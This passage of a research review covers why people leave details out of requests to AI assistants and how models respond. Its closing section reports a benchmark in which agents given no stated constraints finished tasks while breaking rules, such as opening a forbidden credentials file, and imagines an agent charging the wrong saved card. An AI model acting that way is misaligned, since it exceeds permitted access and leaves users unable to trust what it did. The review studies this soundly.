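A quick answer to a specific question suggests, but doesn't prove, that the person already had the preference. The people in the betting experiment could choose between two bets and put a price on each, yet their answers contradicted each other. Consistency is a better sign. An assistant or a researcher could ask about the same trade-off in two different ways, or show the same hotels in a different order a week later. A traveller with a tacit taste should keep picking the same sort of hotel without being able to say why, while the choices of someone without a settled preference should vary.

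Researchers could also vary the first suggestion at random. Half the travellers would see a lively hotel in the centre first, and the other half a quiet one on the outskirts. Everyone could then ask for as many changes as they liked. If the travellers already had goals they hadn't stated, both groups should end up with a similar mix of hotels. If they were forming their goals as they went, each group's final choices should stay closer to the hotel it saw first.

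That could also happen because people got tired of asking for changes and settled for something tolerable. To check, the researchers could show everyone both kinds of hotel at the end and let them switch with one click. Travellers who had settled would switch, while those who had come to prefer what they saw first would keep their choice.

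## Do speakers notice what they have left out?

A traveller who needs a room for a toddler may not mention the child because they think their message already makes clear that they have one with them. People tend to overestimate how well others understand them. But most experiments that measured this gave people fixed wording, and people who choose their own words often make more allowance for the listener.

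### Hearing the tune in your own head

For a 1990 dissertation at Stanford, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers picked from a list of 25 songs and expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs they tapped. Listeners recognised 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

The tappers could presumably hear the melody in their heads, which made it hard to imagine the taps without it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. In the usual explanation, people start from how the message seems to them and adjust for what the other person doesn't know. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too early. A traveller planning a family trip who rereads "a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th" pictures the whole family, and has to make an effort to notice that the same words would suit someone travelling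 alone.

Newton never published the dissertation, and tapping is an unusually poor way to communicate. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested something closer to ordinary speech. In each of 40 pairs, one person read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey a particular meaning, such as who had the gun in "Angela shot the man with the gun". Speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of the time, according to the online essay *Illusion of Transparency*. Listeners had actually understood 61% of the time.

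Speakers who thought a sentence had been understood were wrong about a quarter of the time. A University of Chicago news story, Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, puts this at 46%, but the figures only add up if 46% is the share of *misunderstood* sentences that speakers thought had been understood. Speakers also thought that 12% of the understood sentences had been misunderstood, and 0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% comes to 72%, the share of all sentences that they thought had been understood.

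Speakers could look overconfident here even if they judged the odds perfectly. A speaker who correctly put the chance at 61% for every sentence would say "understood" every time, and so appear to expect 100%. But Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to people who knew the intended meanings, and these listeners didn't systematically overestimate. This suggests that the speakers' overestimate was real, and that knowing the meaning isn't enough to cause it. Keysar's explanation is that the mental effort of speaking makes it harder to notice how unclear the words are.

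### Email, friends and spouses

Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, had students send each other serious and sarcastic statements, either by email or as voice recordings. Both groups expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time. Partners who heard a recording were right 73% of the time, but those who read an email were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. The writers seem to have made no allowance for the missing voice. In another of the paper's experiments, writers were less overconfident if they had first read their statements aloud in the wrong tone, as we would expect if they had been "hearing" the intended tone in their heads.

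People may be even more overconfident with those they know well. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011), in *The closeness-communication bias*, had people from 24 married couples say phrases such as "What have you been up to?", each with four possible meanings, to their spouses and to strangers. The speakers faced away from their listeners and guessed how many of the ten phrases each listener had understood. They expected their spouses to do better than strangers, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. An experiment with 60 students in close pairs had similar results.

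Being married helped surprisingly little, given that the couples had been married for 14 years on average. But the researchers chose which meaning each speaker had to convey, which removed much of the usual advantage of knowing someone. A husband may know that his wife often asks "What have you been up to?" when he is late, but that doesn't help if the researchers have told her to hint at a surprise party. With only 12 sessions, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for spouses.

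Savitsky and colleagues also tracked listeners' eyes while a friend or a stranger told them which objects to move around a grid. Some objects were hidden from the speaker, who might say "the mouse" when the listener could see both a computer mouse and a toy one. Listeners looked at the hidden object about equally often with friends (63%) and strangers (65%), but were slower to correct themselves with friends. They picked up the wrong object on 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. This supports the idea that people start from their own view and adjust, although here the listeners, rather than the speakers, adjusted too little.

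In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), from Keysar's laboratory, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers did a similar task with 12 phrases. The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers knew this, but still expected the Americans to pick the right one of four meanings half the time.

| What people tried to convey | Expected success | Actual success |
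|---|---|---|
| A song, by tapping | 50% | 2.5% |
| One meaning of an ambiguous sentence | 72% | 61% |
| Tone, by voice recording | 78% | 73% |
| Tone, by email | 78% | 56% |
| One of four meanings, to a Mandarin speaker | 70% | 44% |
| One of four meanings, to someone who knows no Chinese | 50% | 35% |

The Mandarin results replicate the speakers' overestimate, but a replication by an independent laboratory would be more convincing. The listeners were even more overconfident than the speakers. Those who shared the language thought they had understood 85% of the phrases. The curse of knowledge can't explain the listeners' overconfidence, because nobody had told them the intended meanings. General overconfidence probably also explains some of the results.

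Most of these experiments also prevented people from rewording an unclear message. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a hospital study by Vivian Chang and colleagues that is closer to real life. Junior doctors finishing a shift briefed their replacements in their own words. For 60% of patients, the replacement didn't pick out what the departing doctor considered the most important information, yet the doctors thought the briefings had gone well. Some replacements may have understood the briefing but disagreed about what mattered most.

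### When people can choose their own words

Ferrell and Rohde (2026), in *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, had 80 people listen to a story containing ambiguous sentences, such as "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars". A cartoon made clear which reading was correct, for example by showing a moose with binoculars. When participants retold the story to someone who hadn't seen the cartoon, they removed the ambiguity 73.9% of the time. But some of them may have described the picture without thinking about the listener, so a comparison with people who retold the story to nobody would help.

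*Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?* is better evidence that people do think about the listener. Pairs of people took turns telling each other how to move objects around a grid, and they were more likely to use clear wording when the objects in front of them made an ambiguous instruction easy to misunderstand.

*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) tested what speakers do when they know the listener can see things they can't. In 83 pairs, one person typed a description of an object in a grid and the other had to click on it. On some trials, curtains hid parts of the grid from the person typing. When the speaker could see only one star, "star" would have been enough to distinguish it from the other visible objects, but speakers used 1.25 more words on average with curtains than without them. They mostly added the star's colour or texture, in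 case another star was hidden.

A second experiment, with 116 pairs, reused a harder task from a 2003 study by Keysar and other colleagues. For example, the speaker might see a cassette tape, while the listener could also see a roll of sticky tape. Listeners chose the hidden object on 51% of the critical trials when speakers had to use the original script ("the tape"), but on 20% when speakers used their own words. The script therefore seems to have caused many of the mistakes.

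The scripted results replicate the 2003 experiment, and listeners made even more errors. However, listeners made almost no errors when Hawkins and colleagues tried ambiguous instructions in their simpler task. The researchers attribute this to the easier task and don't consider it a failed replication.

Their explanation for all this is that imagining someone else's view takes effort, and partners share that effort sensibly. In their model, the speaker scores each possible description with the rational speech act formula, once for the visible objects alone and once allowing for what might be hidden, then combines the two scores:

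U = w × U(allowing for hidden objects) + (1 − w) × U(visible objects only)

The weight *w* runs from 0, for a speaker who ignores the curtains, to 1, for a speaker who takes full account of them. The speaker chooses *w* to maximise

V(w) = P(listener picks the right object) − βw

where β is how hard it is to take the other person's view. If this takes no effort, the best weight is 1. At β = 0.1, it is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. In this simulation, the speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at a weight of 0.235, and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. A speaker at 0.33 has thought just enough to give the fullest description, so thinking harder wouldn't change what they say.

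The first experiment doesn't support this compromise, because the weight that best fitted people's descriptions was close to 1. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter. They also didn't vary how hard it was to take the listener's view, so neither experiment tests that part of the model directly.

Speakers could also tell from the curtains exactly where the listener might see something different. The traveller typing into an assistant's text box has no such reminder that the assistant can't see the toddler.

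### Is it bias or sensible economy?

People who leave things out only to save words should know that a short message is risky. They might send it anyway, but they should underestimate its chance of working about as often as they overestimate it, so consistent overestimates suggest bias.

But people can also save effort by thinking less about the listener, and then they may misjudge the odds without realising it. Here Hawkins's model is hard to distinguish from the idea that people adjust too little, because in both cases people stop thinking about the listener before they have fully accounted for what the listener knows.

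One way to tell them apart is to reward accurate guesses. If people are economising sensibly, they should then think harder and guess better. The speakers in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* overestimated their success by 26 percentage points despite having an incentive to make themselves understood, but that incentive gave them no extra reason to guess their success accurately.

In the second experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs saw each mistake and tried again, and the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Savitsky's speakers, by contrast, never found out how they had done. Overall, the evidence suggests that people overestimate how well others understand them, but can learn to allow for each other when they see their mistakes.

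Conversation doesn't always provide that kind of feedback. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes how Y. Bassok booked a ticket by phone and spelled out the surname as "B.A.S.S.O.K." The travel agent said OK and sent a ticket for Y. Bass, apparently having heard the last two letters as "OK."

### Would easier typing help?

Dictation should help a traveller who left their toddler out of the request to save effort. It should not help one who thinks the toddler is obvious, because they see no reason to mention the child, however easy it is. That traveller will add the detail when the assistant replies, "Here are some rooms for one adult."

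Most people are probably somewhere in between. Keysar and Henly's speakers expected to succeed 72% of the time, so they knew they might fail. But even a modest overestimate can matter. The earlier formula compares a short request with a long one. If the long one has a 99% chance of working and a penalty of 0.4 for its extra words, a speaker who gives the short one a 72% chance will send it, but a speaker who gives it a 61% chance will send the long one.

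A correction after a misreading isn't enough to show why the traveller left the toddler out. A traveller who thought the message was clear would correct the assistant, but so would one who was saving effort or had forgotten to mention the child. It would help to ask the traveller, before the assistant replies, how many guests they expect it to book for. "Two, obviously" suggests they thought the message was clear. "Probably one, but I'll fix it later" suggests they were saving effort, and "oh, I forgot to say" suggests the detail hadn't come to mind.

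### Can people predict what an AI will do?

People don't necessarily expect an AI to understand them as well as a colleague would. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) said they gave AI more detailed instructions because they didn't trust it to work out unstated context. But even detailed instructions can leave out what the work is for.

People seem to start from their own view when predicting an AI's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made economic decisions, such as choices about risk, and predicted what an AI would choose for a human user. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also tended to expect the AI to make the same choices they had made themselves. This resembles the curse of knowledge, but participants weren't predicting how the AI would interpret a request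 they had written.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, came closer to testing that. They had 80 people write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The predictions differed significantly from the researchers' scores on 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse.

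However, the researchers calculated those scores from activity inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed the instructions, not from the chatbot's actual replies. Shorter instructions also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers set the top of their scale using instructions designed to be as extreme as possible, and participants may not have had such extremes in mind when they rated empathy out of 10. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore come from comparing two different scales.

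*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) has more direct evidence that people's written instructions leave out something useful. AI agents predicted people's choices better from data about them than from prompts the people had written. When an AI wrote the prompts instead, the agent matched 73% of choices, about as many as the agent that had the data. So written prompts can convey people's preferences well enough, but the ones people wrote themselves often didn't. The paper attributes this to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Some of them may also have thought their prompts already covered those preferences.

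## What makes a request to a computer hard to write?

A traveller typing to an assistant has to guess what it can do and what information it already has. They may not know whether telling it that they have a toddler would be useful. Unlike a chat window, which has one empty box for everything, a hotel booking site has a box for the number of children. This reminds the traveller to mention the child and shows that the answer matters.

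### What an empty box leaves to the user

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps between people and the things they use. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of working out how to do what you want, such as finding a booking site's filter for family rooms. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of interpreting the result, such as telling whether "request received" means there will be a cot in the room. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a door handle can cause both problems.

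Norman divided the use of a machine into seven steps, from setting a goal to judging the result. The second step is forming an intention, or deciding what exactly to do about the goal. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that designers could mostly take this step for granted. Someone who clicks a word processor's Bold button already knows they want bold text. Language models save people from learning menus, but leave them to form and describe the whole intention themselves. The *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between someone's first intention and a request that would get a good result. It has three parts:

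- The *capability gap* is not knowing how to set up the task so that the system can do it. The traveller doesn't know whether the assistant can search reviews for complaints about noise, so they don't know whether "quiet" is worth typing.
- The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request. "Quiet" might bring up an adults-only hotel, and "family-friendly" might bring up the children's disco.
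- The *intentionality gap* is not having a clear enough idea of a good result to judge the one that arrives. A traveller who hasn't thought about where the child will nap may be delighted by a hotel with a rooftop bar.

The intentionality gap overlaps with the problem of unformed goals. The other two can stop someone who knows exactly what they want.

Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of asking for a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" takes no thought, but to ask for a heartwarming five-minute toast with a humorous twist and a mention of golf, the user has to imagine writing the toast. Many people skip this, which mostly saves them thinking, because a passable toast will do. Similarly, the traveller may only think of a cot by imagining the first evening in the room.

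The paper supports this account with theory and an analysis of three existing interfaces, not with measurements of how users think. It also says that slight changes in wording can produce very different results, which was probably a bigger problem with the models of 2023 than it is now.

### Noticing what you would do without thinking

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) compare using generative AI to managing a team. A manager has to know what they want, break it into tasks they can explain, and judge the work that comes back. This requires *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and control your own thinking.

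People writing to a senior colleague usually adopt a suitable tone without deciding to. To ask an AI for that tone, they first have to notice that they would have used it. Similarly, a parent choosing a hotel might skip every place above a nightclub without ever thinking "no nightclubs".

If so, practice could make some preferences harder to state. An experienced traveller may check the important things so automatically that they never think to list them. Subramonyam and colleagues make a similar point about explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

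Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish this self-awareness from mental effort in general. Typing takes effort but little self-awareness, so replacing it with dictation is unlikely to help people who haven't noticed what they want.

Tankelevitch and colleagues draw their evidence from other researchers' studies. In one, people who weren't AI experts struggled to get started when asked to improve a chatbot by writing instructions. They also avoided effective instructions even after an interviewer had demonstrated them, so lack of self-awareness can't have been the only problem. In another, writers found it harder to instruct an AI than to give it text to continue, because instructing it meant they had to stop thinking about their story. Tankelevitch and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether people with more self-awareness write better requests.

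### Do people ask less when asking takes more work?

Search engines provide the most direct test of how much effort a request takes. Economists expect people to use less of something when its price rises and to replace it with something else. By the same reasoning, a searcher who finds queries hard to write should write fewer of them and read further down each list of results.

The model behind this prediction, which Ong, Järvelin and colleagues (2018), in *QWERTY*, also use, is

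g = α Q^β A^(1−β)

Here *g* is the amount of useful material found, Q is the number of queries, and A is the number of results examined per query. α is how good the searcher is at turning this work into useful finds, and β sets how much depends on writing queries as opposed to reading results. If each query takes time *q* and each result takes time *a*, the total time is Q(q + aA). The quickest way to reach a given *g* is to examine

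A = (1 − β)q / ((2β − 1)a)

results per query, provided that β is between ½ and 1. Suppose β is 0.6, a query takes 15 seconds and a result takes 10. The searcher should then examine three results per query. If a query takes 30 seconds instead, they should examine six and write 37% fewer queries.

Leif Azzopardi, Diane Kelly and Kathy Brennan tested the prediction in *How Query Cost Affects Search Behavior* (2013). They randomly assigned 36 undergraduates to a standard search box, a structured form that took more physical work to fill in, or an interface that suggested queries. As predicted, students with the structured form submitted fewer queries and examined more documents per query than the others. The suggestions were expected to have the opposite effect, but they made no reliable difference compared with the standard box.

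The experiment had only about 12 students per interface, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Suggestions may also save little work, since people have to read them. Students with the structured form spent longer on their first query and saved more relevant documents, so the extra work didn't make their results worse. But the researchers supplied the search topics, so the experiment can't show whether people leave out more of their own goals when writing takes more work.

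Ong and colleagues looked at typing speed instead. Their 36 participants each searched on six topics, and the researchers grouped the 213 usable searches by how fast the person had typed:

| | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words typed per minute | 24 | 46 | 73 |
| Queries per topic | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Characters in the finished query | 31.6 | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| Results marked relevant per query | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

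Fast typists wrote more queries, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that they would need fewer results from each query, but the differences in the last row weren't significant. Fast typists wrote shorter queries, although the researchers had expected longer ones. Multiplying the averages suggests that they still wrote more altogether, about 85 characters per topic compared with 54 for slow typists.

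This study can't show that typing speed caused any of these differences. The fast typists were younger, and the researchers measured speed from the first key press to the last, so anyone who stopped to think about a difficult query counted as a slower typist.

Still, if trying again is easy, people have good reason to send something short and see what comes back. Jo and colleagues suggest that subscriptions encourage this, because each extra prompt feels free once someone has paid for the month. Easier typing could therefore make a traveller's first message shorter, even if they have said more by the end of the conversation.

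### Does it help to speak instead?

People can speak much faster than they can type, especially on a phone. If typing is what stops people from mentioning details, their spoken requests should be more detailed.

In *Talk Me Through It*, Ponochevnyi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people read a short text, imagine a chart of the information in it, and tell a virtual assistant how to make it. Spoken instructions averaged 175 words and typed ones 80, but different people did the speaking and the typing, and the researchers asked the speakers clarifying questions along the way. When 19 people later did both, their first spoken instructions averaged 78 words and their typed ones 58, a much smaller gap.

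Ponochevnyi and colleagues call the spoken instructions richer, but their own counts from the first comparison suggest that much of the extra length was repetition and self-correction:

| Share of instructions that included | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the chart, such as titles and axes | 82% | 98% |
| Colour, size or orientation | 24% | 46% |
| Position, order or number of parts | 28% | 45% |
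| Repetition, self-correction or comments on the description itself | 61% | 20% |

More of the typed instructions specified what the chart should look like, perhaps because people could reread them and see what was missing.

Extra words can also make a request harder to answer. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents* (2026) compared clean prompts with casual spoken versions of the same content. The casual versions were 23% longer, and models answered them less accurately. Removing the filler words didn't restore the accuracy.

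In *Say What* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026), 919 programming students tried to solve problems by describing to an AI the code they needed. They could speak or type, and 88.5% only typed. On the first of the three main problems, 52% of typed prompts worked the first time, compared with 35% of spoken prompts that students sent unedited. The second problem had a similar gap (58% and 38%), but the difference on the third wasn't significant.

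The students chose whether to type or speak their prompts, so those who spoke may have differed in ability from those who typed. Many students complained about transcription errors, and some may have felt silly talking to a computer during a class exercise. But if typing had been a serious burden, more students would probably have tried the microphone.

Speaking may also help people think of more to say. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones but covered a wider range of ideas. Similarly, a traveller who talks at length about a trip might eventually mention the toddler. But the finding may not apply to hotel requests, because they don't reward people for coming up with new points as debates do.

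### Briefing an AI for months of work

A long wait for the result should make people write longer requests. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 professionals each chose a project that would take months, such as designing a musical instrument or planning a home renovation. They wrote one brief for a human colleague and another for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs averaged 175 words for colleagues and 346 for AI.

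Briefs for colleagues and briefs for AI both usually included the project's purpose, its goals and some milestones. The briefs for colleagues gave a general direction and left open how to proceed. Those for AI were more prescriptive, with detailed lists of what to produce, where to look for information, and when to stop and check in. One participant told the AI to wait for approval before starting a literature search.

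Participants thought an AI would follow an instruction literally but miss its intent. For example, one worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to pick something simple.

Participants also wanted to spare their colleagues a lot of reading. One said they wouldn't give a person 5,000 files, but that an AI's time didn't seem to matter. This fits Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's idea that partners in a conversation try to minimise their joint effort. Extra detail takes time to write in either case, but only a colleague has to spend time reading it. So the AI briefs may have been longer partly because participants worried less about boring the reader, though the study can't separate this from distrust.

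Each person briefed both readers on the same project, so the project's length doesn't explain the difference. But all the participants worked at the researchers' institution and had a lot of experience with AI. They also never handed the briefs over, so we don't know whether the extra detail would have helped.

The traveller could leave out the toddler even in a brief this long, while naming three websites to search, asking for five hotels in a table, and forbidding any booking without approval.

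### Why people seldom say what was wrong

A traveller who can't think of everything beforehand could correct the first result instead. They would still be making a request rather than answering a question, but seeing a noisy hotel on the screen would help remind them that they wanted a quiet one.

People don't always take this opportunity. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which only about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Anthropic's figure for users refining results was far higher, but it measured a different behaviour. Neither figure shows how often people stay silent about a result they dislike. Many of the ChatGPT users may have been satisfied with the first answer.

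Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out what stops them from giving useful feedback, and identified four barriers:

| Barrier | What happens |
|---|---|
| Common ground | The conversation drifts from the original goal, and the user starts again or gives up |
| Verifiability | Checking the answer takes work, so the user skips it |
| Communication | The user can't explain what is wrong |
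| Informativeness | The user gives too little detail for the assistant to fix the problem |

One participant admitted, "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it", and seven others said something similar. Another said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it", and three others agreed. Both effort and wording seem to matter, but 16 interviews can't show which matters more. Some of the five less experienced users hadn't realised they could give feedback.

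The researchers then built a version of ChatGPT with six features to help people overcome these barriers. Twenty people tried both versions and gave better and more frequent feedback with the new one. This suggests that people often have something useful to say but need help saying it. However, they may have used the new features more than they otherwise would because they knew they were in a study.

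### How beliefs about the assistant change the request

People's beliefs about an assistant can make their requests shorter or longer. According to Jo and colleagues, people who overrate an assistant give it poorly specified problems, and people who underrate it resort to generic commands. But the professionals in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, who also had doubts about AI, wrote twice as much.

Someone who thinks an assistant is bad at guessing what they want has a reason to say more, while someone who thinks it couldn't use the extra detail has a reason to say less.

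| What the traveller believes | What the traveller might type |
|---|---|
| It will work out what I need | "Lisbon, weekend of the 12th" |
| It takes everything literally | A full page of instructions |
| It can only search by place and date | "Hotel in Lisbon, 12th to 14th, one room" |

The first and last requests are almost the same, so a researcher reading them couldn't tell whether the traveller overrated the assistant or underrated it.

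There is some evidence for each belief. *How To Do Things With Prompts* reports that the share of task requests stating the action the user wanted fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. For example, a user might paste in an essay without saying "edit this". Part of the fall came from follow-up messages such as "to English", where the earlier conversation made the task clear, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. This fits the paper's view that users increasingly trust the system, but different people were using ChatGPT by 2025, and some of the trust may have been justified because the models had improved. A preliminary sample from an online community about prompt writing showed the opposite trend.

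People can also underrate an AI assistant. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which people expected an assistant to follow rigid rules, like a database lookup. Someone who expects this has little reason to mention that they sleep badly.

Beliefs may also change the style of a message more than its content. In *Mind the Gap*, people wrote shorter, blunter messages to AI assistants than to human agents, but included about as much substantive detail.

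Researchers could test how often people leave out a preference because they think the assistant can't use it. They could tell half of a group of travellers that the assistant can check hotels for street noise, tell the other half that it can't, and give everyone the same reminder that noise might matter. If more people in the first half asked for a quiet hotel, the difference would show how many leave out the preference for this reason.

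## What do AI assistants do with requests that leave things out?

A traveller who doesn't mention their toddler is relying on the assistant to guess the missing detail or ask about it, as a good travel agent would. Assistants are fairly good at guessing what almost everybody wants, such as a summary at the top of a long answer. They are much worse at noticing what a particular person forgot to say, and they usually carry on without asking.

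### Requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The requirements came from published prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' mistakes, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of three annotators found important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and automatic checks measured how well the replies met both the stated and the unstated ones.

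The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models met many of the other requirements some of the time. By the 98% standard, they did best on format (70.7%), since most people want similar layouts. They did worst on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. A cot is this sort of requirement, because most guests don't need one.

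The models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts even when nobody stated them. People seem to spend some of their effort on details they don't need to state.

The 41.1% probably overstates how well the models fill personal gaps. The annotators could see that a weather warning mattered without knowing anything about the user, but they couldn't have known to list a personal detail such as having a two-year-old.

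An assistant that correctly guesses what a user left out may also stop doing so when the company updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. A user who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no warning of the change.

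Stating every requirement also caused problems. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models overlooked others simply because there were so many. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%. When the researchers had a program choose which requirements to state, it dropped about half of them, and Llama's overall accuracy rose by 3.8%.

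Few travellers would write 19 requirements, and newer models may handle long lists better. Still, the best request seems to be one that states what the assistant would otherwise get wrong, and users can't easily know what that is.

### When the missing details arrive later

Many people expect to fill in the details as they go. Laban and Hayashi simulated this with 600 instructions from existing tests of six skills, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the version split across messages, a simulated user began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then revealed at most one more fact per message.

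The 15 models, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97% to 68% on Python programming and from 97% to 44% on database queries. Models that got all the pieces together in one bulleted list did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

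Repeating the user's earlier messages helped, but only partly. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the six tasks:

| How GPT-4o got the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating all the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final recap | 76.6 |

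The models became somewhat less capable and much less reliable. Their best runs were only 16% worse than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation averaged about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then stick with those answers after the user had supplied the real facts. For example, an assistant that has already recommended a room above a bar might suggest earplugs when the user mentions a toddler, instead of recommending a quieter room.

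The simulated user was set up to supply the next fact, whereas a real traveller could object if the model suggested a room above a bar. The experiment could therefore overstate the losses in real conversations. But the simulated user also gave out every fact eventually, and the conversation stopped as soon as the model got the answer right, so the model often had several chances. Laban and Hayashi think the losses in real conversations are probably larger.

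Newer models still lose accuracy on split instructions. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Training can help more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### When an agent finishes the job but breaks a rule

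An agent acts on its guesses, so a bad guess can have worse effects than a poor answer. *AM-Bench* took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs, and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that feed a model information and run its tools.

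| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule.

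Users are less likely to notice when an agent breaks an unstated constraint than when it misses an unstated goal. An agent that misses the goal usually delivers nothing or something plainly different from what the user wanted, but one that breaks a constraint can still produce exactly the right result. In the directory task, for instance, an agent failed if it opened a forbidden credentials file, even if the final permissions were correct. The user would have to read the log of the agent's actions to find out.

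Suppose the traveller wants to pay for the hotel with a personal card, but the browser also has a work card saved. The agent books a quiet family room within budget but charges the work card. The confirmation looks right, and since the traveller didn't think of the card when making the request, they probably won't think to check it now.

Agents are also less likely to get help with a missing constraint than with a missing goal. An unclear goal makes it hard to proceed, so the agent has a reason to ask, but it can finish the job without knowing that a constraint exists. Agents in the experiment never got a reply to their questions, so some tasks went unfinished because the agent had sensibly stopped to wait for an answer. The researchers estimated that if every question had brought back the full instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with missing goals, but only from 0%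 to 3.2% with missing constraints.

The researchers deliberately put restricted tools within reach and scored the agents against rules that the request didn't state, so the 0% doesn't mean that agents break every rule people forget to mention. A careful employee might guess that credentials are off limits but might still break some of the other rules. Nobody has tested people on the same tasks.

The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest average success when something was unclear or missing, so choosing the most capable model doesn't solve the problem either.

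### Good citations for the wrong question

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three of them on questions with details removed or blurred. The researchers sorted each response by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The ranges below cover three sets of questions in their vaguest form:

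| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware | Fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 35.5–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 25.8–64.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40.0–60.2% |

Answer quality here means how well the report covered what the original, complete question called for. It fell most when the researchers removed the scope of the question or replaced technical terms with general ones. Removing preferences, such as the format or the criteria for a comparison, lowered it less.

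One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But when they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the answer still got full marks, because the drug is mostly for serious cases.

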